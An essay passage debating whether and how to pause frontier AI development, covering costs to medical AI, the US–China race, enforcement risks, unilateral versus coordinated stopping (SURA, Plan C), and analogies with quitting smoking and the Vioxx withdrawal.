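|---|---|---|
| The leading developer delays by itself | A competitor catches up | The lead may last only a few months |
| One government imposes a moratorium | The government lifts it | Work moves abroad or to the military, or the moratorium lasts too long |
| Countries agree on a prohibition | The countries lift it | Some countries cheat, enforcement becomes oppressive, or the ban becomes permanent |

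**Delayed medicine.** In Bostrom's model, delay is deadly because the model assumes that superintelligence would greatly extend life. On a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, the physician Emilia Javorsky argues that the medical AI now producing results is much narrower. Systems that read mammograms or predict drug toxicity learn from carefully prepared data, and she says start-ups and universities develop them. A pause limited to the most advanced general models could let this work continue.

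Javorsky also thinks medicine lacks experiments more than intelligence. She cites estimates that medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, compared with every 50 years in the 1950s, and says the number of new treatments has nonetheless stayed roughly flat. Doubling every 73 days would mean 32 times as much knowledge after a year, so the estimate must measure publications or data rather than understanding. Her spending comparison is more informative. Companies are putting more than $540 billion into superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026, while the US National Cancer Institute receives $7.2 billion. But investors who abandoned data centres would not necessarily fund cancer research instead. Javorsky also has a stake in the argument, because she works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Her case suggests that a short pause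 would harm patients much less than Bostrom's model implies, but it can't rule out that a superintelligence would find ways around slow experiments.

If only the more cautious developers stop, less careful ones will do a larger share of the work. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Scott Alexander's argument that safety rules would not cause the United States to lose its lead. He estimates that the country has about ten times as much computing power as China and that the rules would add at most 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training. These figures are much less reassuring about a pause than about tests and audits, because a pause would stop American training altogether while Chinese companies carried on. This shift to less careful developers is the most serious of the claimed harms of a pause by one country, and an agreement that included China would prevent most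 of it.

To enforce a long pause, officials would have to monitor computers and perhaps punish research, and emergency measures often outlast the emergency. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979. The hostages came home in January 1981, but his successors were still renewing the emergency more than 40 years later. Matthew Petti argues in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and concentrating control of it. A character in the dialogue *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* points out that an agency founded to prevent extinction won't necessarily pursue that goal, just as an AI won't necessarily pursue the goal its makers intended.

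A law that expires after a year unless the legislature renews it would keep these powers from becoming permanent, but it would also let companies resume if a divided legislature failed to vote, even if no one had solved the safety problem. Wiblin's guest prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause suggests that development will restart automatically, whereas a moratorium forces society to decide. For a first pause of a few months, automatic expiry still seems the better choice, since little new enforcement machinery would exist and legislators would soon have to review the results.

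SE Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, rejects the whole idea. He thinks AI is a roughly normal science that may be more dangerous than physics or biology but needs similar precautions, and that campaigning for a ban makes it harder to win better measures, such as safety tests and rules for releasing models. If he is right about the danger, a pause has drawbacks and almost no benefit. But many normal sciences have paused particular experiments, as geneticists did in 1974, so treating AI as a normal science doesn't rule out a limited pause.

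### Giving up smoking or withdrawing a drug

Unlike a tumour, which can't be persuaded to stop growing, AI companies could stop training models tomorrow, and this strengthens the moral case for action. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

Quitting smoking may therefore be a closer comparison than chemotherapy. Doll and colleagues (2004) followed British doctors for 50 years and found that smokers died about ten years earlier than people who had never smoked. Quitting at 50 regained about six of those years, and quitting at 30 regained almost all ten. A smoker benefits from quitting even if nobody else does, but an AI company may not benefit from stopping alone. Suppose five companies are building superintelligence, and the risk of catastrophe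 is 20 percent if any of them continues and 2 percent if they all stop. The first four to stop would not reduce the risk, and the fifth would reduce it by 18 percentage points. In reality, a company that stopped early might slow the race a little or encourage others to stop, but most of the benefit would still depend on the remaining companies.

Withdrawing an unsafe drug is a better comparison in some ways, because a company makes the product and a regulator can order it off the market. In September 2004 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Drug law also requires a company to show that a drug is acceptably safe before selling it, and many safety advocates want the same burden of proof for AI. But Merck could compare patients on Vioxx with patients on a placebo, and its customers escaped the drug's risks once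 they stopped taking it, regardless of what other companies sold. If OpenAI withdrew from AI, its customers would still be exposed to any superintelligence that someone else built.

A room full of smokers is a better comparison, because a person who quits still breathes everyone else's smoke. In 2004 Ireland banned smoking in almost all enclosed workplaces, including pubs, so no landlord had to ban it alone and risk losing customers to nearby pubs. Ireland didn't need a treaty to protect people in its own pubs, but no country can protect its citizens from superintelligence built abroad through domestic law alone.

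People who fear AI disagree about what a company's employees should do while there is no joint agreement. Some favour SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Alexander opposes it and wants to keep open what he calls Plan C, in which the most safety-minded companies race ahead, use their lead to make their AI safe, and release it just before the others catch up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that people should follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. Plan C fails this test because a company that wrongly thinks itself the most responsible will follow it too, speeding up the race.

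Buterin is right that good intentions can't distinguish the companies, since each can claim to have them. But his rule doesn't address the usual defence of Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, which is that less careful rivals would carry on. Mowshowitz points out that Alexander still supports a global pause. Since both would prefer everyone to stop together, they disagree less in practice than it seems.

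A pause may be easier to arrange than it sounds. Gyges, who opposes one, notes that training the most advanced models takes so much computing power and electricity that perhaps five companies can do it. A pause would have to cover far fewer businesses than Ireland's smoking ban, which applied to thousands of pubs, though the American and Chinese governments would probably have to enforce it.
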